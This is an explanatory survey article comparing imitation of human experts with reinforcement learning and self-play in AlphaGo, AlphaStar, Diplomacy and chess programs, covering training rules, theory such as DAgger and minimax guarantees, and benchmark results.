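# Imitating human experts versus reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, AlphaStar and other game-playing systems

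## Imitation, self-play and the three games

A program can learn a game such as Go by copying the moves of strong human players (imitation learning, or behaviour cloning), by playing against itself and reinforcing whatever wins (reinforcement learning, or RL), or by doing one and then the other. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player in 2015, learned from human games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used human replays throughout its training, and some of the strongest programs for the board game Diplomacy still keep their play close to that of people. The usefulness of human examples therefore seems to depend on the game. The question of how much they help also arises for language models, which developers train first on demonstrations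 and then with RL.

### Policies and the two training rules

These programs train a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The probability of move a in position s is written p(a|s). In practice, the policy is a neural network, and imitation and RL both adjust its weights to make a particular move more or less likely. They differ in who chose the move and in what determines whether it becomes more or less likely.

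Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, write the imitation rule as

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

Here σ stands for the weights of the network and Δσ for the change to them in one training step. The position s comes from a human game, and a is the move the human played there. The derivative gives the direction in which the log-probability of that move rises fastest, and ∝ means "proportional to", because the programmer chooses the size of the step. The RL rule looks almost the same:

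$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

The letter ρ now denotes the weights. s_t is the position at turn t of a game the program played against itself, and a_t is the move it picked. The new symbol, z_t, is the result of that game for the player whose turn it was, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Suppose a policy gives three moves A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the human in the training game chose B, the imitation rule raises the probability of B and lowers the other two, regardless of who won. Under the RL rule, the policy samples a move, say A, from its own probabilities. A then becomes more likely if the policy wins the game and less likely if it loses, in which case the probability A loses goes to B and C.

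Imitation training treats good human moves and blunders alike, so developers filter the data. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar on 971,000 replays by players from the top 22%, then on 16,000 winning replays by much stronger players. Imitation has the advantage of a definite target in every position. RL gets one number per game and applies it to all the program's moves, including brilliant moves in a lost game, so it takes many games to distinguish good moves from bad. AlphaGo's RL stage used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, whereas the whole human data set came from 160,000.

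### Search, value networks, self-play and the KL penalty

A policy can play without search by picking a move directly from its probabilities. Most strong programs add search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaGo's search runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u, where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the policy's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The search therefore tries high-probability moves early, and a move's bonus shrinks as its visits increase. When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

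Diplomacy needs a different kind of search because all players move at once. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) compute an approximate equilibrium for the current turn only and assume that all players follow an imitation policy after that. AlphaStar does not use search during play.

A search that stops before the end of the game needs a way to evaluate the position it reached. A value network estimates who will win from that position, or with what score. Developers train it to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the actual result z. AlphaGo's value network generalised poorly from human games. Neighbouring positions from one game are nearly identical and share a single result, so the network memorised games, and its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. When Silver and colleagues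 trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

AlphaGo Zero joins these parts in a way that blurs the line between the two training rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), train one network, with a move output p and a value output v, to minimise

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

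The first term trains the value estimate, and the last keeps the weights θ small, with c setting how strongly. The middle term trains the network to imitate π, the move probabilities produced by the program's own search. If π instead put all its probability on a human's move, the middle term would be the ordinary imitation objective, which the same paper used to train a network on human data for comparison. AlphaGo Zero still counts as RL because the search that produces its targets is its own and improves as the network does.

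Self-play is RL in which the opponents are current or past copies of the learner. AlphaGo drew its opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions to avoid overfitting to the latest one. Self-play can also cycle among strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Vinyals and colleagues saw this as a serious risk in StarCraft II, so they used league training, which is self-play against a population that includes agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

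The KL penalty is a cost for moving away from a reference policy, usually one that imitates people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write a player's aim as

$$\tilde{u} = u - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

where u is the expected reward, π is now the player's policy, τ is the human-like reference and λ sets the price of departing from it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/τ) over the moves the player makes. It is zero when the two policies agree. If people play a move 1% of the time and the program plays it always, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6, so compared with simply copying people the move pays only if it adds more than 4.6λ to the expected reward. AlphaStar carries such a penalty to keep its exploration varied. In Diplomacy,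 Bakhtin and colleagues use it to keep the program's play compatible with that of the humans at the table.

### Elo ratings

Go researchers report strength in Elo points. Only differences between ratings carry meaning, through the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with R_A and R_B the two ratings. A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning and a lead of 600 gives 97%. (Both DeepMind Go papers print the formula with the natural exponential in place of the power of 10. Their own worked values fit only base 10: the AlphaGo paper equates 230 points with 79%, and the exponential version would give 64%.) StarCraft II's ladder uses MMR, or Match Making Rating, which Vinyals and colleagues describe as "similar to Elo".

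Ratings from separate tournaments cannot be compared because the zero point of each scale is a matter of choice. One scale in the AlphaStar paper assigns zero to a bot that never acts, while AlphaGo's developers anchored their scale to the rating of Fan Hui, the European champion. Ratings can also drift upwards when programs have mostly played one another. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their AlphaGo Zero ratings because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

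Diplomacy studies mostly report an average score instead. Under the usual sum-of-squares system, each player's share of a draw is the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. In a seven-player game, a player as strong as the others averages one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Go, StarCraft II and no-press Diplomacy

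The games differ in ways that affect what imitation and self-play can do. The figures below for Go and StarCraft II come from the AlphaGo and AlphaStar papers. The number of Diplomacy actions is an estimate from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020).

| | Go | StarCraft II, one against one | No-press Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
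| Players | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Hidden information | None | Enemy units outside the sight of one's own | The orders others are giving this turn |
| Length | About 150 moves | About ten minutes, with thousands of actions | Until someone holds 18 of 34 supply centres, or the survivors agree to a draw |
| Possible actions | About 250 per move | About 10^26 per step | 10^21 to 10^64 joint actions per turn |
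| Need to cooperate | None | None | Almost unavoidable |

Go is the simplest case because both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and a program that knows the rules can work out the exact position after any sequence of moves. That makes search practical, although 150 moves with 250 choices each allow roughly 10^360 games, too many to examine exhaustively.

StarCraft II is also zero-sum, but it runs in real time. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and sends out scouts to learn what the opponent is building. *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Calderone and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed the game as a harder test for RL than most earlier ones, citing the partially visible map and the hundreds of units to control.

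In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. They write orders for all their units in secret and reveal them together. All units are equally strong, so a lone attack on a defended province fails. To make progress, a unit needs support from another, which may belong to a different player. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders a unit from Paris into Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich, so neither gets in. If France's unit in Marseilles supports the move, France wins Burgundy by two to one. Germany cannot stop this alone, but Italy can cut the support by attacking Marseilles.

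*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes Diplomacy as designed so that a player is unlikely to win without help from others, even though only one can win. Most AI researchers study the "no-press" variant, which forbids messages, but players still signal through their orders. According to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), they can offer an alliance by supporting a stranger's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. The Swiss convoy is a convention that works only because other players read it the same way, so nothing in particular would lead a program that has never seen human games to discover it.

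Diplomacy also has a two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) uses it to separate two difficulties of the full game. The variant removes the need for allies but keeps the large number of possible moves. One player may command 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, which gives about 10^24 combinations.

### The imitation ceiling

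The imitation ceiling is the level beyond which more training on the same human moves stops making a player stronger. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues write that expert data, even when reliable, "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. They make this claim in the introduction and cite a 1984 book on expert systems, so it is better read as a motive for the experiment than as a finding. They do not specify there where the ceiling lies. It could be below the level of the people copied, since Bakhtin and colleagues report that behaviour-cloned policies have underperformed the humans they were trained to imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

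Talk of a ceiling runs together three questions that need different experiments.

How strong does a pure imitator get? Games between the imitation policy and people, or programs of known strength, settle that.

Comparing RL that starts from an imitation policy with RL that starts from scratch shows whether human data helps a later RL stage. Vinyals and colleagues give a reason to expect a benefit in StarCraft II. A policy that has learned to fight well with ground units will at first use aircraft clumsily and lose, so RL pushes it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile, whereas human replays give it examples of such play.

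Testing whether human data holds the RL stage back requires continuing the same two runs until both level off, because an early lead from human data can hide a lower final strength. A KL penalty complicates the comparison because it keeps pulling the policy towards human play long after the imitation stage ends.

An imitator's playing strength can be a poor guide to its value as a starting point for RL. A weak imitator may still be an excellent starting point, and RL may never move away from the style of play it learned from a strong one.

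Published comparisons seldom isolate any of this, because the training signal, the search and the network tend to change together. AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 Elo, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. That 1,446-point gap can't all be credited to the absence of human data, because the network design changed too. Silver and colleagues tested the effect of design by training old and new networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains were measured in a separate test with a smaller network, so they can't simply be subtracted from the 1,446. Search matters even more. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, below the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui with search in 2015.

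The same care applies in Diplomacy, where Gray and colleagues' agent SearchBot beat its own imitation policy by a wide margin without any RL. AlphaStar allows a cleaner comparison because its imitation-only and final versions share a network design and neither uses search. The difference between them shows what RL added to imitation in StarCraft II, but not how well RL would have done without imitation.

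## Theory: what limits an imitator and what self-play guarantees

An imitator can be weaker or stronger than its teachers, depending on the data and on how it chooses moves from its predicted probabilities. RL has different limits because its objective does not include human moves. For two-player zero-sum games, there is also a theorem about where self-play leads.

### Why an imitator can be weaker than its teachers

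Imitation training minimises −log p(a|s), where a is the human's move in position s. Suppose a policy gives that move a probability of 0.9 and another move, C, the remaining 0.1. The loss is −log 0.9, about 0.105, whether C is almost as good as the human's move or loses the game immediately. The objective therefore penalises disastrous errors no more than minor ones.

Rare disasters add up over a game. In Go, each player makes about 75 moves. If a program has a 1% chance of a losing mistake on each of its moves, its chance of getting through the game without one is

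$$0.99^{75} \approx 0.47$$

A program that avoids losing mistakes on 99% of its moves would therefore lose more than half its games to an opponent who punished every such mistake. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises the share of games without a losing mistake from 47% to 69%. Developers usually report how often an imitator predicts the human's move, which gives little information about how often it makes losing mistakes.

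The objective also favours habits that help prediction but hurt play. Modern Descartes' blog essay *Training AlphaGo's Policy Network* (2016) points out that Go professionals usually answer close to the last move. A network therefore predicts well by favouring nearby moves, but then fails to play elsewhere on the board when it should. The essay includes no measurements, but the mechanism follows from the objective.

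Modern Descartes also mentions a lack of "reading", Go players' term for working out a sequence of moves in their heads. A game record contains the moves a professional played but not the variations they considered and rejected. An imitator may copy a sacrifice correctly and then miss the follow-up that justified it.

### Compounding errors and DAgger

A mistake also changes which positions the program faces next. It trains on positions from games between strong humans, but during play it reaches positions through its own moves. A poor move may lead to a position unlike any in its training data, where the program is more likely to err again. Strong players seldom make bad moves, so their games also contain few examples of how to punish one.

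Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate in a convenient form. Let T be the number of moves and suppose that each move costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator departs from the teacher's move, averaged over the positions the teacher reaches. The expected total cost J then satisfies

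$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where π̂ is the imitator and π* the teacher. The imitator has T chances to leave the teacher's path, with an average probability of ε each time. Once it has left, each of up to T remaining moves can cost 1. With T = 75 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost could be as high as 56 out of a possible 75. There are problems in which the cost really does grow with the square of T, so nobody can improve the bound in general. But it is a worst case, in which the imitator never finds its way back.

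In a game that ends in a win or a loss, the total penalty is at most 1, so the same argument gives a smaller bound of Tε, or 0.75 in the example.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, has the teacher label the positions that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's games.
2. Let the policy play, and record the positions it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what to play in each of them.
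4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it and return to step 2.

For a policy with error rate ε on the positions it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong move can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. Suppose no single mistake costs the teacher more than 2 percentage points of winning chances. The learner's extra chance of losing is then at most 0.02 × 75 × 0.01, or 1.5 points. If one mistake can lose the game outright, u is 1 and the bound goes back to Tε. DAgger therefore promises most where a good player could still recover from the learner's errors. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., it outperformed earlier imitation methods.

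DAgger needs a teacher that can choose an action in any state the learner reaches, which an archive of old games can't do. In DAgger's Super Mario Bros. experiment, the teacher was a planning program. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly supplies target moves for the positions reached in self-play.

For years, the quadratic bound made plain behaviour cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. In 2024, Foster and colleagues revised that picture with a result that Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate. If the imitator minimises the log loss above on n complete games, and the teacher always plays the same move in a given position, then with probability at least 1 − δ

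$$\text{shortfall in expected reward} \lesssim \frac{R\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

R is the largest total reward a game can give, Π is the set of policies the learner can represent, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The length of the game does not appear in the bound because longer games offer more chances to go wrong but also supply more labelled moves. The bound can still depend on length through Π, for instance if the learner needs a separate rule for every turn. If the teacher varies its moves, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

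This result assumes that Π contains the teacher's policy, which is doubtful in Go. A strong human may read out a long sequence before moving, and a network of fixed depth may be unable to reproduce that calculation in one pass. The gap between the teacher and the nearest policy in Π is called misspecification error, and according to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which small errors amplify again when the learner can't represent the teacher.

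The other assumption is that the learner's goal is only to match the teacher, errors included. Sriraman and colleagues consider a learner that sees a noisy teacher but is meant to play as well as that teacher would without the noise. In each position, the teacher makes its intended move with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws a move from a noise distribution. When η is 10%, only about one 75-move game in 2,700 contains no noise. They prove that the number of recorded games the learner needs can grow exponentially with game length T once η exceeds roughly 1/T, even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. If the learner can query the noisy teacher about positions from the learner's own games, the number needed grows only with the square of T. In their experiments on modular arithmetic and school mathematics, a method of this kind did about as well as cloning when the teacher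 was clean and far better when it was noisy.

### Why an imitator can be stronger than its teachers

Pooling several players can remove errors that each of them makes alone. Suppose every position offers two plausible moves, one right and one wrong, and three players each have a fixed habit in every position. Each player's habit is right in 60% of positions, independently of the others. The most common move among the three is then right in

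$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$$

of positions. With 11 such players, the figure is 75%.

An imitator gets this gain only if it plays the most common move. Where two of the three players choose A and one chooses B, a network that has learned their games perfectly gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3. If it draws its moves from those probabilities, it is right 60% of the time overall, like the players it copied. More generally, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that when every position is equally likely to come from any of the teachers, an imitator that samples from its learned probabilities earns the average of their rewards, so it can't beat the best of them.

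The remedy is a lower sampling temperature. The network's scores are divided by the temperature τ before they become probabilities, so τ = 1 leaves the policy unchanged and a value near zero makes it play its most likely move almost every time. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote among the teachers.

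They tested the idea on chess, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained separate 50-million-parameter transformers on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The input was the moves as text, with no representation of the board. Each transformer then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose ratings the researchers had calibrated on Lichess.

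At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 network). The network with a cutoff of 1500 did not surpass its teachers. By Stockfish's evaluations, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 network's average winning chance after its moves by only 2.15 percentage points, but the gain exceeded 5 points in some positions. This pattern fits the idea that a low temperature averages away occasional blunders.

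Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players' moves varied most in the 1000 data set, less in the 1300 set and least in the 1500 set. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Three cutoffs are thin evidence. Both successful networks finished near 1500 despite the 300-point difference in their data, which is also consistent with a limit in the networks themselves. Still, two networks clearly beat the ratings of everyone they had learned from, so an imitator is not strictly limited to the level of the players it imitates.

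Later chess experiments also suggest that temperature matters. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports a tournament among ten configurations of a chess policy that plays without search. When the policies sampled their moves, their ratings spanned about 670 Elo, and policies that concentrated more of their probability on a few moves did better. In a tournament where policies always played their top move, ratings spanned about 30 Elo.

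Majority voting fails when the experts share a mistake. If most club players fall for the same trap, the most common move is a mistake. When experts make different mistakes, the most common answer can be right even if most of them are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts about fictional people and places. They trained the language model GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts, who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to the experts' own 20% at temperature 1.

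Abreu and colleagues also describe skill selection, a gain that does not depend on a vote. Suppose player A finds the right move in 90% of openings and 50% of endgames, and player B does the reverse, so both average 70%. If A supplies 80% of the opening positions in the data and B supplies 80% of the endgames, an imitator that simply samples will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. This does not contradict the proof in *Transcendence*, because that proof assumes all teachers are equally likely to supply any position. A third gain, skill generalization, comes from combining facts that no single expert knows all of.

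*Mixture of Masters* (2026) offers some evidence of selection in chess. It trained separate networks on the games of individual grandmasters and used another component to choose among them according to the position. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, this combination did better than a uniform average of the same networks and better than combinations of networks trained on randomly divided data. Results against such a weak opponent don't show that the combination outplays the grandmasters.

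The noisy-teacher result implies that removing errors from recorded games is very hard, yet the chess experiment did it. The two are compatible because *Transcendence* assumes unlimited data that covers every position, whereas Sriraman and colleagues count how much data a learner needs in the worst case. Real chess falls between these two cases. Most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the archive, so the network cannot take a vote among recorded moves and must generalise from similar positions.

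Even a perfect vote can only choose among moves that humans already play fairly often. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence of solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

### Policy improvement

RL evaluates a move by what happens after it, so a move that no human plays can still become the program's first choice. Suppose a policy chooses move A 60% of the time and move B 40% of the time in some position. If its later play stays the same, the policy wins 50% of games after A and 55% after B. The value of the position is therefore 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 55 = 52%. The advantage of a move is the value of playing it minus the value of the position, so B has an advantage of +3 percentage points and A has −2. A policy that always plays B here and changes nothing else wins 3 percentage points more often.

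The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, extends this to every position at once. For an old policy π and a new one π′,

$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

V is the expected result and A_π is the advantage under the old policy. The average is over games that the new policy plays. If the new policy picks only moves with an advantage of zero or more, it can't be worse than the old one. Policy improvement repeatedly estimates the current policy's advantages and shifts probability towards moves with positive advantages. Against a fixed opponent, with a finite number of positions and exact values, the process stops only when no move has a positive advantage. The right-hand side is then at most zero for every alternative policy, so none does better.

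In practice, the values are estimates from a limited number of games, and the program learns nothing about moves it never tries. Updating a neural network also changes its play in many positions at once, so improving its play in one position may worsen it in another. These limits depend on computation, exploration and the network rather than on how well the best human plays. AlphaGo Zero uses search as its improvement step.

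The lemma compares policies against one fixed opponent. In self-play the opponent changes as well, so repeated improvements can still form a cycle.

### The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

Some self-play methods provably avoid this problem in two-player zero-sum games. Let u(π, σ) be the first player's expected result when the players use policies π and σ. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

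$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_\sigma \max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma) = v$$

The number v is the value of the game. A minimax policy guarantees the first player at least v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a policy that keeps the first player from getting more than v. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero and the minimax policy plays each option a third of the time.

One way to find such a policy is to keep each player's regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned per round by using the best single policy throughout against the opponent's actual moves. In the hedge algorithm, which Bakhtin and colleagues adapt for Diplomacy, an action's probability rises exponentially with the average reward it would have earned so far. Each player's regret falls towards zero as the rounds go on.

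Suppose that both players have average regret of at most r. Write ū for the first player's average result, and π̄ and σ̄ for the averages of the policies the two players used over all rounds. Then

$$u(\pi,\bar\sigma) \le \bar u + r \ \text{ for every } \pi, \qquad u(\bar\pi,\sigma) \ge \bar u - r \ \text{ for every } \sigma$$

The first inequality restates the first player's low regret, and the second does the same for the opponent, whose reward is −u. Some policy π earns at least v against σ̄, so ū is at least v − r. The average policy π̄ therefore earns at least v − 2r against any opponent. This argument uses no human examples, and it shows that π̄ approaches minimax play as r shrinks.

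The guarantee applies to the average policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest policies can keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors while their average settles at a third each. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that trains only against its newest copy and then plays with its final network. The theory also requires a finite game and enough memory and computation. Bakhtin and colleagues add that the version that learns the value of each position must visit every position infinitely often during training. No program comes close to this in Go or StarCraft II, so the theorem explains why self-play can work without human data but doesn't guarantee how well any particular program will play.

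Minimax play is also a narrower goal than beating every opponent by as much as possible. In a balanced game, it ensures that a player at least breaks even on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax policy only breaks even on average, even against someone who always chooses rock.

An imitator doesn't gain this security by copying players who have it. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study cloning from games between two minimax players. Their bound on how much an opponent can exploit the clone contains a factor that compares how often the best counter-strategy reaches each position with how often the original players did. If the counter-strategy leads to a position those players never reached, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. For any method that learns only from recorded games, they construct a game in which the clone stays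 exploitable even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the rules. The problem goes away if the learner can ask a teacher what to do in new positions, as in DAgger.

The argument for self-play doesn't apply to games with more than two players or games that require cooperation. Self-play may still work in such games, as it has in six-player poker, but the theorem doesn't explain that success. The argument relied on a single number, ū, that gives one side's result and, with the sign reversed, the other's. With three players, either of the others may gain what one player loses, and low regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium that doesn't protect a player against every combination of opponents.

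Cooperation adds a difficulty that more computation can't remove. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Self-play could settle on either rule, and a program that learned to keep left would crash in a country where people keep right. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which minimax policy self-play finds, because each guarantees the same minimum expected result against any opponent. When a program has partners, it has to find the convention they use, such as the Swiss convoy in Diplomacy.

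## Benchmark results: how strong imitation-only players became

The Go programs of 2014 to 2016 that learned only by predicting human moves played well below the strongest players in their training data. In chess, imitation-only programs do well against weaker club players but play below expert level. Unless stated otherwise, the programs described here play without search.

### Go before AlphaGo

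Amateur Go ranks count down from about 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate scale. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network on 81,000 professional games. In professional games not used in training, its top-ranked move matched the professional's 41.1% of the time. The same design reached 44.4% when they trained and tested it on games by strong players on KGS, a Go server.

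Both networks won at least 85% of their games against GNU Go, a traditional program that plays at roughly 6 to 8 kyu. They won 14% and 12% of their games against Fuego, which plays at roughly 2 to 3 kyu. Clark and Storkey estimated the networks' strength at about 4 or 5 kyu, a level that normally takes a person years of study but is far below professional level. The estimate is based on games against two opponents whose own ranks are approximate.

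Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a 12-layer network and 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games. Weaker players had supplied more of these games than stronger ones, so they gave the network the rank of the player to move as an extra input. During play, they set this rank to the maximum, 9 dan. The network correctly predicted 55.2% of moves and beat GNU Go in 97.2% of games. It also played Pachi, a program that judges moves by playing out simulated games, or rollouts. The network won 47.4% of games when Pachi used 10,000 rollouts per move and 11.0% when Pachi used 100,000.

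The rank input affected how well the network played. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49.2% of games when it imitated a 1 dan player and 67.9% when it imitated a 9 dan player. By the Elo formula, that difference is about 136 points, far less than the gap between human players of those ranks.

### Accuracy and playing strength in Go

Among the networks that Maddison and colleagues trained, the more accurate ones also played better. The pattern does not hold when Clark and Storkey's networks are included, even though all the networks played against the same version and level of GNU Go.

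| Network | Games copied | Moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, small network | Professional | 36.8% | 71% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers, 16 filters | KGS | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | KGS | 44.4% | 86% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers, 128 filters | KGS | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 6 layers | KGS | 51.2% | 84.4% |
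| Maddison and colleagues, 12 layers | KGS | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Clark and Storkey's small network won 71% of its games, while a network in the KGS study by Maddison and colleagues won 3.4%, although both had an accuracy of about 37%. One possible reason is that the KGS network could see how recently each stone was played, which reveals the last move and makes prediction easier. Clark and Storkey left this information out to discourage their network from habitually playing near the last move. They cite an earlier network whose accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without such an input. The comparison can't isolate the effect of this input, because Clark and Storkey's network also had more layers and learned from professional games. Maddison and colleagues did not test whether the input hurt play.

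A 6 dan player who co-wrote the KGS study tried to predict moves from the same test set and got 52% right, with a standard error of nearly 6 points. The 12-layer network was therefore about as good as he was at predicting expert moves, but later results suggest that such a network plays several ranks below him.

In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2016) had their programs play ranked games against people on KGS. Their network correctly predicted 57.1% of moves, about 2 percentage points more than the earlier network. The first program, darkforest, settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Two later versions learned to predict the next three moves (their own, the opponent's reply and their own answer) from about 75,000 professional games. The better of these, darkfores2, held a stable 3 dan and won 72.6% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts.

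Tian and Zhu overstate the case when they stress that a 2-point gain in accuracy came with a win rate against Pachi more than six times higher (72.6% versus 11.0%). The 57.1% accuracy is for the simpler set of inputs that darkforest used, whereas the 72.6% win rate is for darkfores2, which had different inputs, training games, targets and learning rates. Darkforest won 27.3% of its games against Pachi. If Pachi was equally strong in both studies, which used different versions of it, the rise from 11.0% to 27.3% is worth about 190 Elo points and the rise from 27.3% to 72.6% another 340. So most of the improvement came after darkforest, from changes that had little to do with predicting the next move more often. Training on two or three future moves instead of one raised the win rate against a lighter setting of Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points.

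Even so, a small difference in accuracy can matter a great deal. The recorded games average roughly 200 moves, or about 100 for each player, so two percentage points amount to about two extra matching moves per game. A network with 57% accuracy departs from the expert's choice about 43 times in 100 moves, and just one of those departures can lose a large group of stones. Accuracy gives every move equal weight, although Tian and Zhu note that "some moves are much more critical than others".

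Their programs judged the whole board well but sometimes failed to keep an important group alive. They also lost an occasional game to a ladder, a sequence in which one player chases the other's stones across the board until they run out of room. Strong players usually see how a ladder will end and don't play out a losing one, so game records contain few examples. Neither program relied entirely on what it had learned from human moves, because Tian and Zhu added a small search module for ladders, and Maddison and colleagues had given their network an input that marked successful ladder captures.

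A full search helped much more. In the KGS study, the expert's move was among the network's ten most likely moves 94% of the time, so a search could concentrate on a few good candidates. With 75,000 rollouts per move, darkfores2 rose from 3 dan to 5 dan.

### Chess programs that imitate a chosen rating

Much of the work on imitation in chess has aimed to build programs that play like a person of a given rating, including the mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks called Maia on games from Lichess. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each network predicted players' moves best at or near its own band, with peak accuracies of about 51% to 53%.

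Strong engines predicted human moves less accurately than Maia. The best version of Stockfish in the study matched 41% of human moves, and the best version of Leela Chess Zero matched 46%. Leela is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, Go and shogi. Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so the researchers left it out. They did not measure how well Maia plays. They mention that 12 million games of self-play are enough for Leela to go from random moves to superhuman strength.

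Later programs predict human moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) combines all the skill levels in one network. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie, a transformer with 355 million parameters, on 91 million blitz games (in which each player has a few minutes in total). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the most accurate current predictor of human chess moves. On a common test set of 884,049 positions, the original Maia networks predicted 51.6% of moves correctly, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%. Monroe and colleagues judge Maia-3 by its predictions, which are little evidence of how well it plays.

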